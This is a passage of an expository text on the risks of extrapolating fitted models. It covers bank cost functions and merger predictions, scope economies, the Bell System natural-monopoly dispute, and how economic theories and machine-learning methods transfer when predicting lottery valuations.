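| 5 to 10 | 55 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 10 to 25 | 62 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Above 25 | 50 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Below NOK 5 billion, where 89% of the observations lie, the elasticities from the three forms differ by at most 0.03, but they diverge for the largest banks. The translog elasticity rises steadily with size, because it is the slope of a parabola, and indicates diseconomies for the largest banks. The Fourier and spline elasticities rise above one for medium-sized banks and then fall below it again. All three average 0.94 or 0.95 over the whole sample, so the averages give no reason to prefer one form to another.

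Humphrey and Vale attribute the lower costs of the largest banks to consumer lending. In the spline model, an extra NOK 100 of consumer loans costs about NOK 16 at banks with assets of 5 to 10 billion and about NOK 10 at banks above 25 billion. They suggest that small banks know their borrowers personally, while the largest ones can spread the cost of computer systems for screening and monitoring over many loans. This explanation is plausible, but the pattern comes from only 50 observations.

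A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two models fit the same data, strongly favored the Fourier form over the translog. The corresponding comparison between the spline and the translog was inconclusive. The similarity of the Fourier and spline curves is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Humphrey and Vale first used six segments for the spline and report that adding a seventh among the smaller banks brought its curve closer to the Fourier one.

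To predict the effects of 26 mergers between 1988 and 1997, the study used the fitted function to calculate each acquiring bank's average cost in the year before its merger. It then repeated the calculation with the two banks' loans added together, keeping the acquirer's input prices and the payment technology unchanged. The difference between the two results is the predicted effect of size alone.

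With the mergers weighted by size, the translog predicts that average cost falls by 0.16%, the Fourier form 2.06%, and the spline 3.09%. The merging banks' average cost actually fell by 43.6% from the years before their mergers to the years after. For all banks, it fell by 40.8% over the same periods, mostly because interest rates dropped and payments became electronic. Humphrey and Vale take the difference of 2.81 percentage points as the effect of merging. This estimate agrees fairly well with the Fourier and spline predictions.

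That figure is a small difference between two large ones, and it depends on the method of comparison. If the merging banks' costs had followed those of all banks, they would have ended at 59.2% of their starting level. They ended at 56.4%, about 4.7% lower than expected, which is a larger saving than any of the three functions predicts. Humphrey and Vale also added indicators for past mergers to the cost functions and estimated savings of between 2.1% and 8.2%. These estimates are all well above the translog's 0.16%, but they don't show whether the Fourier form or the spline is closer.

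The results also depend on how the mergers are weighted, because one merger accounts for half of all the lending that changed hands. If each merger counts equally, the translog predicts a 0.27% rise in average cost, the Fourier form a 0.02% rise, and the spline a 1.07% fall. The actual change, calculated similarly, is a fall of 2.41 percentage points, so the Fourier form's apparent success comes from a few large mergers.

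Humphrey and Vale report the six largest separately. Together these account for 87% of the lending involved.

| Growth in the acquirer's loans | Actual change in average cost | Translog | Fourier | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126% | −4.4% | 1.3% | −6.8% | −10.8% |
| 80% | −4.0% | 3.7% | −7.8% | −8.7% |
| 13% | 15.6% | 2.2% | −1.1% | −1.7% |
| 98% | −8.8% | 1.1% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| 17% | −0.5% | −0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
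| 49% | −1.6% | 0.8% | 4.6% | −2.2% |

The flexible forms get the direction right for the top two mergers but exaggerate the savings. The translog gets the direction wrong for both. Across all six mergers, the translog and the Fourier form each get the direction right twice, and the spline does so three times. The average error is 6.6 percentage points for the translog and the spline, and 7.5 for the Fourier form. Predicting no change would have given an average error of 5.8 points.

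Humphrey and Vale accept that their functions poorly predict how an individual merger will change costs. Banks' own predictions are no better, since they almost always announce savings but costs fell in only 13 of the 26 cases. Savings can fail to appear because, for example, computer systems are hard to combine or the two managements clash. Humphrey and Vale therefore recommend the functions only for estimating the average effect of mergers, where the evidence favors the flexible forms.

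Even on the average, the test is easier than a real forecast, because the cost functions were fitted to all twelve years of data, including the merged banks' costs after they merged. A competition authority would have had to decide without those observations. Including them also means that most of these predictions concern sizes the data cover, however thinly, so they are little evidence about a bank far larger than any in Norway. For such a bank, the Fourier waves would repeat, and the spline would extend the slope estimated from the 50 observations in the top group.

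### Banks that make only one product

Banks offer several products, and a bank that makes all of them may spend less than separate banks that each make one. Economists call such savings scope economies. They matter for proposals to split banks by activity rather than by size. With two outputs, q₁ and q₂, and input prices held fixed, the usual measure is

scope = [C(q₁, 0) + C(0, q₂) − C(q₁, q₂)] / C(q₁, q₂).

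If two specialized banks would each spend $65 million to produce what one joint bank produces for $100 million, scope economies are 30%.

The formula requires the cost of a bank that makes none of one product. Pulley and Humphrey (1991), in *Scope Economies*, point out that few banks have zero output of any product and even fewer make only one. Estimating that cost is extrapolation in the strict sense, unlike the case of the Norwegian mergers. It is the reverse of the earlier dairy example, because nearly every bank makes both products and the question is about banks that make only one.

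The translog can't answer the question at all, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Researchers often replaced the zero with a small positive number, but the result depends heavily on which number they chose. Take a translog in which both outputs are measured relative to the median bank:

ln C = 0.5 ln q₁ + 0.5 ln q₂ + 0.05(ln q₁)² + 0.05(ln q₂)².

A bank with the median amount of both products has a cost of 1. The next table gives the scope economies that result from different substitutes for zero.

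| Number used in place of zero | Cost of each specialized bank | Scope economies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.29 | −42% |
| 0.0001 | 0.70 | 39% |
| 0.000001 | 14 | about 2,700% |

As output approaches zero, its squared logarithm grows without limit and eventually outweighs every other term in the formula. If the coefficients on the squared terms were −0.05 instead of 0.05, the specialized banks' costs would shrink toward zero and scope economies would approach −100%. Pulley and Humphrey report that the economist Lars-Hendrik Röller called this the "flip-flop" property. They suggest it as one reason bank studies had found results ranging from large scope economies to diseconomies.

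Checking the regularity conditions would detect only part of the problem. In this example, the check would fail where a product's output is below about 0.7% of the median, because the formula implies that cost rises as output falls further, which contradicts theory. The first row of the table would pass, because the conditions still hold at an output of 0.01.

One proposed remedy, the generalized translog, replaces ln q with the Box–Cox transformation, (q^φ − 1)/φ. This approaches the logarithm as φ approaches zero, but is finite at q = 0 for any positive φ. Pulley and Humphrey estimated φ at between 0.1 and 0.2. They had expected a low value because the model keeps cost and input prices in logs and so fits best when output is nearly in logs too. At φ = 0.1, with output again measured relative to the median, zero output becomes −10 and its square 100, so the squared terms can still dominate.

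Their own solution, the composite form, keeps input prices in logs but makes cost depend on the outputs themselves. For given input prices, cost is proportional to

h = a₀ + a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + ½a₁₁q₁² + a₁₂q₁q₂ + ½a₂₂q₂².

Setting an output to zero just removes its terms. Two specialized banks pay the fixed cost a₀ twice and have no joint term a₁₂q₁q₂. Subtracting the cost of the joint bank cancels everything else, which leaves

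scope = (a₀ − a₁₂q₁q₂)/h.

Scope economies then have two sources. The joint bank saves one set of fixed costs, such as those of a branch network. If a₁₂ is negative, making more of one product also lowers the cost of the other, as when a bank uses what it knows about its depositors to assess their loan applications.

Pulley and Humphrey fitted the standard translog, the generalized translog and the composite form to 205 U.S. banks with assets above $1 billion in 1988. With two outputs, deposits and loans, the composite form explained 96.9% of the variation in log cost (adjusted R²) and the standard translog 97.1%. The composite form gave scope economies of 30%. The standard translog implied that specialized banks would cost over 800 trillion times as much as a joint one when a millionth of the median was used in place of zero, and about three million times as much when a ten-thousandth was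 used.

The three forms agreed closely on scale economies at the median bank, with elasticities of 0.94 or 0.95 in the five-output version. To see how far from the data the forms begin to disagree, Pulley and Humphrey also calculated the cost of splitting production among banks that each specialize in one product but make some of all the others. When each bank made at least 10% of the total output of the other products, all three forms gave similar savings.

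Closer to full specialization, only the composite form gave stable results. Its estimate hardly changed as the other products' share fell from 1% to zero, and Pulley and Humphrey say that this eases their concern about extrapolation. But the stability is weak reassurance, because a quadratic in q changes very little between q = 0.01 and q = 0, whatever the true cost of a specialized bank is.

The fixed cost a₀ is an extrapolation too. It is the predicted cost of a bank that produces nothing, taken from a curve fitted to banks with over $1 billion in assets. The formula also assumes that a bank with one product needs the same fixed costs as a full-service bank. Dividing output into more products therefore raises the estimate of scope economies, because combining them in one bank saves more sets of fixed costs. The estimate is 30% with two outputs, 36% with four and 50% with five. The part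 due to fixed costs rises from 6 to 15 to 26 percentage points, while the part due to joint production stays between 20 and 24.

The estimate of 50% is the least reliable. In the five-output version, all three functional forms implied a negative marginal cost of demand deposits for most banks, which violates a regularity condition even at observed banks. The versions with two and four outputs mostly avoided this problem.

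Humphrey and Vale were more cautious with the Norwegian data, comparing a joint bank with banks that split their lending 90 to 10 because they did not trust a logarithmic function near complete specialization. The Fourier form gave scope economies of −1% and the translog −12%, so separate production appeared slightly cheaper. Their outputs were two kinds of loan, without deposits, so the result doesn't contradict the American one, but it also doesn't confirm that a bank with only one product would cost much more.

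### The largest banks without a fixed formula

To avoid assuming a single shape for the cost curve, Wheelock and Wilson estimated cost separately at each point. They used 887,369 quarterly records on U.S. commercial banks from 1984 to 2006, and a second data set that included the largest bank holding companies, which are firms that own banks. For each estimate, their method fits a linear function to the roughly 6,500 most similar records and gives less weight to the less similar ones, so data on small-town banks don't affect the estimate for a very large bank.

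For each bank, they compared predicted cost at 95% and 105% of its actual outputs. In the last quarter of 2006, they found statistically significant increasing returns at all but nine of the 6,691 commercial banks, and decreasing returns at none. Among the 20 largest organizations in the second data set, this 10.5% increase in output raised predicted cost by about 7.8% on average.

Wheelock and Wilson used this last figure to estimate the cost of capping bank assets at $1 trillion. At the end of 2010, four holding companies exceeded that size, with combined assets of $7.56 trillion. If the same proportional savings hold down to half of Citigroup's 2006 size, two banks of that half size cost about 19% more than one bank of the full size. They concluded that the cap would add about $79 billion a year to costs. The four largest holding companies together earned about $70 billion in 2006, in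 the same 2010 dollars.

Wheelock and Wilson call their calculation "back of the envelope", and it relies on assumptions that the data can't test well. Three of the four holding companies were larger in 2010 than any organization in the data, so they assumed constant returns to scale beyond the largest one observed. They consider this conservative, but it would overstate the cost of a cap if the largest companies had diseconomies of scale. The estimates for the largest banks in the data are also less local than they sound. Even spread over all 92 quarters, 6,500 records amount to about 70 banks a quarter, so the estimate for the largest bank must draw on much smaller ones, which could hide a bend in the curve near the top.

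Avoiding a formula also makes the estimates less precise. Bank costs depend on many variables, and the number of similar records around any point falls quickly as variables are added. Wheelock and Wilson compressed ten of their variables into six to limit this problem. Even so, they calculated that their estimation error was of the same order as an ordinary regression would have with the correct formula and only 15 or 16 observations. Their results were still highly statistically significant across the range of bank sizes.

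Here too, the results depend on which variables the model includes as well as on the shape of the curve. In 2001 the same two economists used a similar method and could not reject constant returns for banks above about $500 million. Their later model added equity capital and income from activities that don't appear on the balance sheet, such as fee-earning services. Larger banks tend to earn proportionately more from these activities, so a model that omits them includes their cost but not their output, which makes large banks look expensive.

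To find out what had changed the result, Wheelock and Wilson fitted the 2001 model to the larger data set. They again found roughly constant returns above the median size when they scaled the median bank's mix of products up and down, but found increasing returns at all sizes when they scaled each bank's own mix. Whether large banks have scale economies thus depends partly on what the analyst counts as output and which path the bank grows along.

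Later studies disagree. Wheelock and Wilson (2018), in *The evolution of scale economies in US banking (replication data)*, found increasing returns in cost for a high percentage of banks in both 2006 and 2015, including most of the ten largest holding companies. *Nonparametric estimation of returns to scale using input distance functions* found that some large U.S. banks had increasing returns between 2000 and 2010, but that the gains were small and worries about the cost of breaking up large banks "seem exaggerated". It estimates how much a bank could reduce its inputs while producing the same outputs, so it does not need input prices, which are often missing or inaccurate.

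Both studies avoid a fixed formula, so the translog's parabola can't explain their disagreement. Robert DeYoung, who spent years on the question, doubts that historical data can resolve it because today's largest banks are too unusual for standard statistical techniques to reveal their scale economies, according to a summary of his view in the Minneapolis Fed's *Size and Regulatory Reform in Finance*. In *Scale Economies Are a Distraction* (2010), DeYoung argues that policy should focus on credible ways to wind up failing financial firms rather than on firms' size.

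Jacewitz and colleagues, economists at the U.S. deposit insurer, the FDIC, responded to such doubts by leaving out every bank with more than $10 billion in assets, accepting that they could then draw no conclusions about larger banks. Using a translog, they estimated that the loan portfolio size with the lowest average cost grew from about $350 million in 2000 to $3.3 billion in 2019. A curve fitted to the 2000 data would therefore have been a poor guide to 2019, even for banks within the size range of that data.

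The confidence intervals around those sizes are wide, probably because the average cost curve is so flat for large banks. In their separate estimates, which don't assume a formula, a bank achieves about 90% of the possible savings by the time its loans reach $300 million, and about 95% by $600 million. Beyond that the curve is almost flat, so small changes in the data can move its lowest point a long way. The translog must still have a single turning point, and beyond it the formula predicts that average cost keeps rising with bank size.

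## The Bell System and the cost of firms that never existed

The bank studies had thousands of firms to compare, but in the antitrust case against the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), economists had to estimate the costs of hypothetical smaller telephone companies from the records of one very large one. The Justice Department wanted to break up AT&T's Bell System, which carried both local and long-distance ("toll") calls. AT&T claimed to be a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve the market more cheaply than several. The 1984 breakup separated local service from long distance.

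### Subadditivity

A firm is a natural monopoly if its cost function is subadditive. Let q stand for the quantities of all its products, here local and toll calls. The cost function C is subadditive at q if

C(q) ≤ C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

for every way of splitting q into smaller outputs q₁ to qₙ. For a firm with one product, average cost that falls all the way up to q guarantees this. With two products, economies of scale are not enough, because the smaller firms could each specialize. Economies of scope are not enough either, because they could each make some of both.

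One cheaper split is enough to disprove subadditivity, but proving it requires knowing the cost of every possible split. The smaller firms in each split must also have the same technology and pay the same input prices as the large one. Bell's history doesn't include such firms. The Bell System of 1947 was smaller than that of 1961, but it used 1947 technology and paid 1947 wages. Because output and wages rose as technology improved, it is hard to tell from Bell's records how much of any change in unit cost came from size.

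### Evans and Heckman's test

David Evans and James Heckman, who worked on the case for the Justice Department, published the best-known test in *A Test for Subadditivity of the Cost Function* (1984). AT&T's experts had fitted a translog that combined all of the company's services into one output. Evans and Heckman kept the translog but treated local and toll calls as separate outputs. They used 31 annual observations, from 1947 to 1977, with prices for capital, labor and materials and an index of technology.

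This translog has 32 coefficients, one more than the number of years. Evans and Heckman reduced these to 21 by imposing two restrictions from economic theory. Homogeneity means that doubling all input prices doubles cost. Symmetry means that the effect of wages on the demand for capital matches the effect of capital's price on the demand for labor. Their own statistical tests rejected both restrictions, as Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi (1988) point out in *More on Breaking Up Bell*. Evans and Heckman also fitted the shares of cost going to each input, which provided more information than total cost alone.

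Evans and Heckman knew that the test required extrapolation and tried to limit it. In *Nonparametric analysis of cost complementarities in the telecommunications industry*, Beresteanu describes the two limits that define what he calls their admissible region. Each hypothetical firm had to produce at least as much of each service as Bell had in its smallest year. Its ratio of local to toll calls also had to stay within the range that Bell had recorded. A year's output could therefore be split only if it was at least twice the minimum, which left 20 of the 31 years, from 1958 on. For each of these years, they gave each of two firms the minimum output and divided the rest between them in various proportions.

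Evans and Heckman originally estimated that in 1961, two firms that split both services evenly would have cost 9% less than Bell. The predicted saving grew as the two firms' mixes of calls became more different, reaching 25% at the largest difference the limits allowed. With the corrected data in their 1986 erratum, this maximum was 22%. Over all 20 years, the corrected maximum ranged from 12% in 1958 to 56% in 1968. From 1962 on, it was at least two standard errors above zero in every year except 1972. Evans and Heckman concluded that the Bell System was not a natural monopoly.

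The admissible region left out the split closest to the one that took place. A firm with only local calls, or only toll calls, falls below the minimum for the other service. Evans and Heckman had good reason to exclude such firms, since the translog can't handle zero output, but their test compared Bell with smaller versions of itself rather than with separate local and long-distance companies.

### The same data with the opposite result

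Charnes and colleagues fitted the same translog with a different method, which they call goal programming. In theory a cost function gives the lowest possible cost, so they required the fitted function to lie on or below every observed cost and minimized the sum of the gaps in log cost. The method doesn't provide standard errors. Their estimates reversed the result in all 20 years. Even the cheapest split would have raised cost by 15% in 1961 and by 86% in 1974.

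They also found that Evans and Heckman had measured total cost in 1967 prices but input prices relative to 1961. In a rejoinder printed with the critique, Evans and Heckman argued that this is harmless in a translog. The algebra supports this, since rescaling a price adds a constant to its logarithm, and a quadratic in the shifted variable is still a quadratic, so the fitted costs stay the same. But the estimates remained in dispute. In an unpublished note, Charnes and colleagues reported that a rerun on corrected data gave a coefficient of 9.0 on the product of local and toll output, compared with Evans and Heckman's 12.2.

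The rejoinder compares several versions of the translog, all fitted to nearly the same records. Some correct for serial correlation, the tendency of one year's error to resemble the previous year's. The table gives the largest saving from splitting Bell in two, with standard errors in parentheses where the method provides them. A negative number means that even the cheapest split would raise cost.

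| Version of the translog | 1961 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and Heckman's regression, corrected data | 22% (14) | 50% (19) |
| Goal programming, corrected data, cost shares required to add up to one | 0% | 31% |
| Goal programming as published in 1988 | −15% | −79% |
| Regression on total cost alone | −105% (72) | −625% (419) |
| Regression on total cost alone, corrected for serial correlation | 52% (21) | 63% (33) |

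Evans and Heckman conclude in their rejoinder that the restrictions and the treatment of serial correlation determine the answer, and that the choice between regression and goal programming matters little. The first two rows support this for the later years. The last two rows differ only in the correction for serial correlation, yet one predicts enormous losses from a breakup and the other predicts large savings. The version that predicts losses fits Bell's costs very closely, with an average error of $49 million over a period when annual cost rose from $2.6 billion to $36 billion.

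Evans and Heckman accept that without added restrictions the data are uninformative about natural monopoly, but they defend their conclusion with two arguments. The first is that their test concerns a necessary condition, so finding a cheaper split is informative even though failing to find one is not. The second is that AT&T had the burden of proving its claim, and they had shown that its evidence no longer supported that claim when one questionable assumption was relaxed. The second argument is persuasive. The first works only if the predicted costs of the hypothetical firms are right, and the table gives little reason to trust those predictions.

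In *A Goal Programming/Constrained Regression Review of the Bell System Breakup*, Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi (1985) argued that economists should test such models by extrapolation whenever possible, because the case depended on how the industry would behave in future. The functions could be tested on records from 1978 and 1979, which Evans and Heckman had not used. The goal-programming function underpredicted Bell's cost by about 3% in each year, and Evans and Heckman's function overpredicted it by 4% in 1978 and 2% in 1979. Both did reasonably well, although they disagreed completely about the effects of a breakup. The two extra years tested predictions only for a slightly larger Bell System, not for a company half its size.

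### Röller's proper cost function

Lars-Hendrik Röller, who named the translog's "flip-flop" behavior near zero output, looked for a function that would at least make economic sense for the hypothetical firms. In *Proper Quadratic Cost Functions with an Application to the Bell System* (1990), he warns that flexible forms with several outputs severely violate the regularity conditions over large regions of output. He therefore restricted the coefficients of a quadratic cost function to make it "proper", or consistent with those conditions, throughout a chosen region. The restrictions make the function less flexible.

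According to Beresteanu, Röller used the same data as Evans and Heckman but extended his function to firms with only one service, and he reached the opposite conclusion. Diewert and Wales, who developed the globally concave forms described earlier, also found the Bell System to be a natural monopoly in a 1991 critique. Röller changed both the functional form and the range of hypothetical firms, so his result doesn't show that the irregularity of Evans and Heckman's function alone made their conclusion wrong. He also had to extrapolate further than they did, to zero output of one service. A proper function rules out absurd predictions there, but the data contain no such firms.

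### Computing the regular region

Salvanes and Tjøtta (1998), in *A Note on the Importance of Testing for Regularities*, asked whether Evans and Heckman's own function made sense where they had used it. They proposed a procedure for calculating the regular region of an estimated translog. With two outputs, it works like this:

1. Choose a year and fix input prices and technology at that year's values, leaving only the two outputs free to vary.
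2. Check that cost is positive and homogeneous. A translog's cost is always positive because the formula gives its logarithm, and the restrictions on the coefficients make it homogeneous everywhere.
3. Calculate the slope of log cost with respect to each log output. Marginal cost is this slope multiplied by average cost, C/q, so it has the same sign. Since each slope is a linear function of the two log outputs, the points where it equals zero form a straight line on a chart of those outputs.
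4. Calculate each input's share of cost, which is the slope of log cost with respect to that input's log price. No share may be negative.
5. Check concavity in input prices at each point. For inputs i and j, with cost shares sᵢ and sⱼ and translog coefficient bᵢⱼ, form a matrix with entries bᵢⱼ + sᵢsⱼ, and subtract sᵢ from each diagonal entry. Concavity requires that this matrix have no positive eigenvalue.
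6. Keep only the outputs that pass every check, and compare them with the outputs of the hypothetical firms.

Salvanes and Tjøtta found that Evans and Heckman's cost function had negative marginal cost in most of the region used to test for subadditivity. The function implied that most of the hypothetical firms could cut their total cost by carrying more calls.

It is possible to check this by hand for 1961, using the coefficients from the 1986 erratum. Evans and Heckman measured every variable relative to 1961, so at that year's prices and technology all the other terms drop out. Let l and t be the logs of a firm's local and toll output relative to Bell's in 1961. The percentage change in cost from 1% more calls is then:

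- for local calls, 0.206 − 16.646l + 12.167t
- for toll calls, 0.504 + 12.167l − 8.969t

At Bell's actual size, l and t are zero, so both figures are positive. They add up to 0.71, so the function implies economies of scale there. The other conditions also hold, with capital making up 54% of cost, labor 35% and materials 11%.

If Bell is split evenly in two, each firm has l = t = ln 0.5, or −0.693, which gives cost elasticities of 3.3 for local calls and −1.7 for toll calls. Each firm could supposedly reduce its total cost by 1.7% by carrying 1% more toll calls. Yet both firms are well within Evans and Heckman's limits, since they have Bell's 1961 mix of calls and are larger than the Bell System was in 1947. They also pass every check on input prices, so an analyst who looked only at cost shares and concavity would have missed the problem.

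The next table shows the effect on the predicted savings when the two firms keep equal shares of local calls but divide toll calls unequally. It gives each firm's predicted cost as a percentage of Bell's.

| Share of toll calls, firms 1 and 2 | Cost of firm 1 | Cost of firm 2 | Saving from the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 45% and 55% | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| 40% and 60% | 53% | 28% | 19% |

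Firm 2's predicted cost falls as it takes on more toll calls, from 45% of Bell's cost when it carries half of Bell's toll calls to 28% when it carries 60%. Firm 1's predicted cost rises as it loses calls, but by less, so the predicted saving grows. Savings that come from this pattern aren't evidence for a breakup.

For both marginal costs to be positive, a firm with half of Bell's local calls would need between 38% and 41% of Bell's toll calls. Two such firms would carry at most 82% of the toll calls between them, so they couldn't serve the whole market. The same problem arises in any two-way split that gives each firm at least 6% of local calls. Every firm that Evans and Heckman allowed in 1961 was much larger than that, since it had to match Bell's 1947 output. Running the test only where the function is regular would therefore leave no splits to test for 1961.

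These boundaries are approximate because the coefficients are imprecise. The −16.646, for example, has a standard error of 4.3. But the size of the coefficients helps explain what went wrong. Bell's local and toll calls grew together, so its yearly outputs lie close to a single curve when plotted against each other. If the log of toll output changes about 1.36 times as much as the log of local output, the large second-order terms almost cancel and the function behaves reasonably. If the two change in other proportions, the terms no longer cancel, and predicted cost eventually drops steeply on both sides of the curve. Bell's records contain very little information about costs in those regions because Bell never operated there.

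### What remains of the result

Evans and Heckman were right to keep their hypothetical firms near the observed outputs. Without those limits, the translog could have produced results as wild as those for specialized banks. But their limits on the size of each output and the ratio between the two still allow a broad area, and Bell's observed outputs follow only a narrow path through it. Evans and Heckman also didn't require the function to be regular inside that area. An analyst needs to do that as well as keep the hypothetical firms near the data.

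Their weaker conclusion, that AT&T had not proved its claim, holds up well. The later disputes strengthen it by showing how little can be learned about smaller firms from Bell's records. Their stronger conclusion, that the data refute natural monopoly, is untenable given the finding of negative marginal costs. None of the reanalyses proves AT&T's claim either, since each relies on its own functional form or restrictions to fill in costs that nobody observed.

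Beresteanu explains why by asking what the data could establish without an assumed formula. Subadditivity can be tested at a given output only if the data cover two smaller outputs that add up to it. If every firm in an industry produces more than half as much as the largest, for instance, no output can be tested, however many firms there are. The requirement is stricter for Bell because local and toll output must both add up, and Bell's data don't meet it. Between 1967 and 1978, its toll output roughly tripled while its local output rose by about 80%. Because toll output grew faster, any two earlier years whose local outputs add up to a later year's have too little toll output between them.

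The local telephone companies provide better data, because there are many of them. But Beresteanu notes that studies of them also contradict each other. In 1992 Shin and Ying studied 58 local companies from before the breakup, found that costs were not subadditive, and thought it implausible that AT&T had been a natural monopoly. In 2001 Wilson and Zhou found the opposite for 66 companies between 1988 and 1995.

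Beresteanu used Wilson and Zhou's data to test instead for cost complementarities, which exist if producing more of one service reduces the marginal cost of the other. The test compares companies that produce somewhat more or less of each service, so it doesn't require data on very small or specialized firms. His method lets the data determine how cost varies with local and toll calls, although it assumes that input prices and company characteristics affect cost separately. He could not reject complementarities, and his estimates suggest they are larger for smaller companies.

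This is limited evidence that providing local and toll calls together saves money. Failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't prove it, and the version he tested concerns the logarithm of cost, not cost itself. A cost function equal to local output times toll output would pass that test, even though producing more of one service would raise the marginal cost of the other. The complementarities he defines also don't imply subadditivity. A local company might save by carrying its own toll calls and still be too large, so we can't tell from his results whether one national company was cheaper than several.

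## Predicting how people value gambles

Predictions of how people value gambles are easier to check than the predicted costs of the smaller telephone companies, which nobody could check because those companies never existed. Economists have asked many groups of people to value gambles, so they can fit a model to one group's answers and test it on another's.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) compared two economic theories with two flexible machine-learning methods in this way. The data come from 44 subject pools (groups of experimental subjects). Subjects gave a certainty equivalent for each of several lotteries with two possible prizes, meaning the sure payment they would find exactly as good as the lottery. If someone finds $3 for certain exactly as good as an even chance of $10 or nothing, their certainty equivalent for that lottery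 is $3.

The pools come from 14 papers, one of which covers 30 countries and supplies 30 of the pools. The pools average about 2,750 answers each, but none has more than 66 different lotteries. In one pool, 179 people gave 1,032 answers about only three lotteries.

### Two theories and two flexible methods

Suppose a lottery pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise. According to expected utility theory, people value it by its average utility, and an extra dollar usually adds less utility the more they already have. For gains, and for η below one, the version in the study gives

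certainty equivalent = [p z₁^(1−η) + (1 − p) z₂^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η)).

The single parameter η measures aversion to risk. The certainty equivalent equals the average payout at η = 0 and falls as η rises.

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) allows people to treat gains and losses differently, and to act as if probabilities were larger or smaller than they are. It replaces p with a weight,

w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ].

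If δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, people treat a 1% chance of the larger prize like a 9% chance, and a 99% chance like a 91% chance. The full version's four parameters are δ, γ and separate exponents for gains and losses.

The flexible methods, a random forest and a kernel regression, take the two prizes and the probability as inputs and include no theory of how people respond to risk. The forest's predictions stay flat beyond its training data, as explained earlier. This kernel regression adds up contributions from the training lotteries without starting from a mean, so its prediction falls toward zero for a lottery unlike any of them.

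### Measuring error in a new pool

Andrews and colleagues define transfer error as the error of a model fitted to one pool and tested on another. They report it in dollars, as the square root of the average squared error.

Errors in dollars are hard to compare across pools because some pools valued lotteries with larger prizes. People in the same pool also often disagree about the same lottery, so even the best formula will be wrong about many of them. Andrews and colleagues therefore also calculate a normalized transfer error, which divides the transfer error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieves when fitted to the test pool itself. A value of 1 means that the transferred method matches this lowest error, and a value of 3 means that its error is three times as large. A third measure, transfer deterioration, divides the transfer error by the same method's error when fitted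 to the test pool. It indicates how much an analyst would gain by collecting new data and refitting.

To forecast the error in a pool that nobody has studied yet, they used every combination of pools they had:

1. Choose one pool for fitting and a different one for testing. With 44 pools there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 such pairs.
2. Calculate the error for each pair.
3. Sort the errors and take the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the forecast interval.

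The interval contains the middle 90% of the errors already calculated, but the guarantee for a new pool is weaker. It assumes that the pools are exchangeable, so that the new one is no more likely to be unusual than any of the others. Adding a 45th pool makes 1,980 possible pairs, and the analyst can calculate errors for only the 1,892 that leave it out, or 43 in every 45. The chance that the new error falls below the 95th percentile is therefore at least 0.95 × 43/45, or about 91%. Allowing for a miss of the same size at the other end leaves a guarantee of 81%. With n pools, of which r are used for fitting, and an upper percentile τ, the general formula is

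coverage ≥ 2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1.

The guarantee holds for any model and needs no assumption about the shape of the errors.

### Accuracy within and across pools

Andrews and colleagues first tested each method on held-out answers from the pool that supplied its training data. The forest and the kernel regression each had lower errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, but the differences were small. On average, CPT's error was 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

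Across pools, the methods differed much more. The table gives the 81% forecast intervals.

| Method | Transfer error, dollars | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| CPT, four parameters | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
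| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The lower ends of the intervals are almost the same, so all four methods sometimes transfer well, but the upper ends are very different. In the worst 5% of pairs, the forest's error is at least 6.4 times the best achievable error, compared with 2.6 times for CPT. The forest is still more accurate than CPT in about 35% of pairs, usually by a little, but in the most extreme pair its error was almost 33 times CPT's. The theories are therefore useful mainly as protection against very large errors.

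Expected utility has the highest error of the four within pools, but the upper end of its normalized error is the lowest across pools. CPT's three additional parameters improve its fit where there are data but make it slightly less reliable elsewhere. Its error in dollars is still slightly lower than expected utility's.

The two flexible methods also differed in their largest normalized error over all 1,892 pairs, which was 33 for the forest and 6.8 for the kernel regression, close to CPT's 6.0. This is probably because they extrapolate differently. A forest trained on lotteries worth thousands of dollars will predict thousands for a $10 lottery, while the kernel regression predicts values near zero far from its training data, so its error can't be much more than the lottery is worth.

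### The same lotteries in 30 countries

The forest's large errors may occur because it is too flexible and fits the quirks of one group of people, such as a local superstition about prizes containing a particular digit. If so, a forest trained on one group should also predict poorly for another group that valued the same lotteries.

The 30-country study makes it possible to check this because subjects in 29 of the countries valued the same 27 lotteries, and those in the other valued 23 of them. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with only these 30 pools, the forecast intervals for transfer error in dollars were indistinguishable across the methods. Small differences remained on the other two measures.

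This result distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. From one country to the next, the lotteries stay the same but people may value them differently. A method fitted to data from Peru can't predict that people in Poland are more cautious, so theory gives no advantage. Between papers, the lotteries change too, so a method must predict how people value lotteries it wasn't trained on, and the theories do much better at this.

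The 30 countries account for 870 of the 1,892 pairs in the main analysis, so almost half of those pairs required little or no extrapolation. The forest's overall record therefore looks better than its record on unfamiliar lotteries.

CPT is also quite flexible, which is a further reason to doubt that flexibility alone explains the gap. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a test that fits a model to randomly generated patterns of valuations and compares its error with that of a simple baseline. Scores range from 0, for a model that could fit any pattern, to 1, for a model that does no better than the baseline. A common version of prospect theory scored 0.28 on two-prize lotteries. A good fit to such data is therefore weak evidence for the theory, because the theory would also have fitted many patterns that people don't show.

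The comparison of countries has a weakness. All 30 pools come from one study, so they probably share experimental procedures as well as lotteries. Pools from different papers differ in both, and either difference could have made the forest's predictions worse.

### Which lotteries cause the trouble

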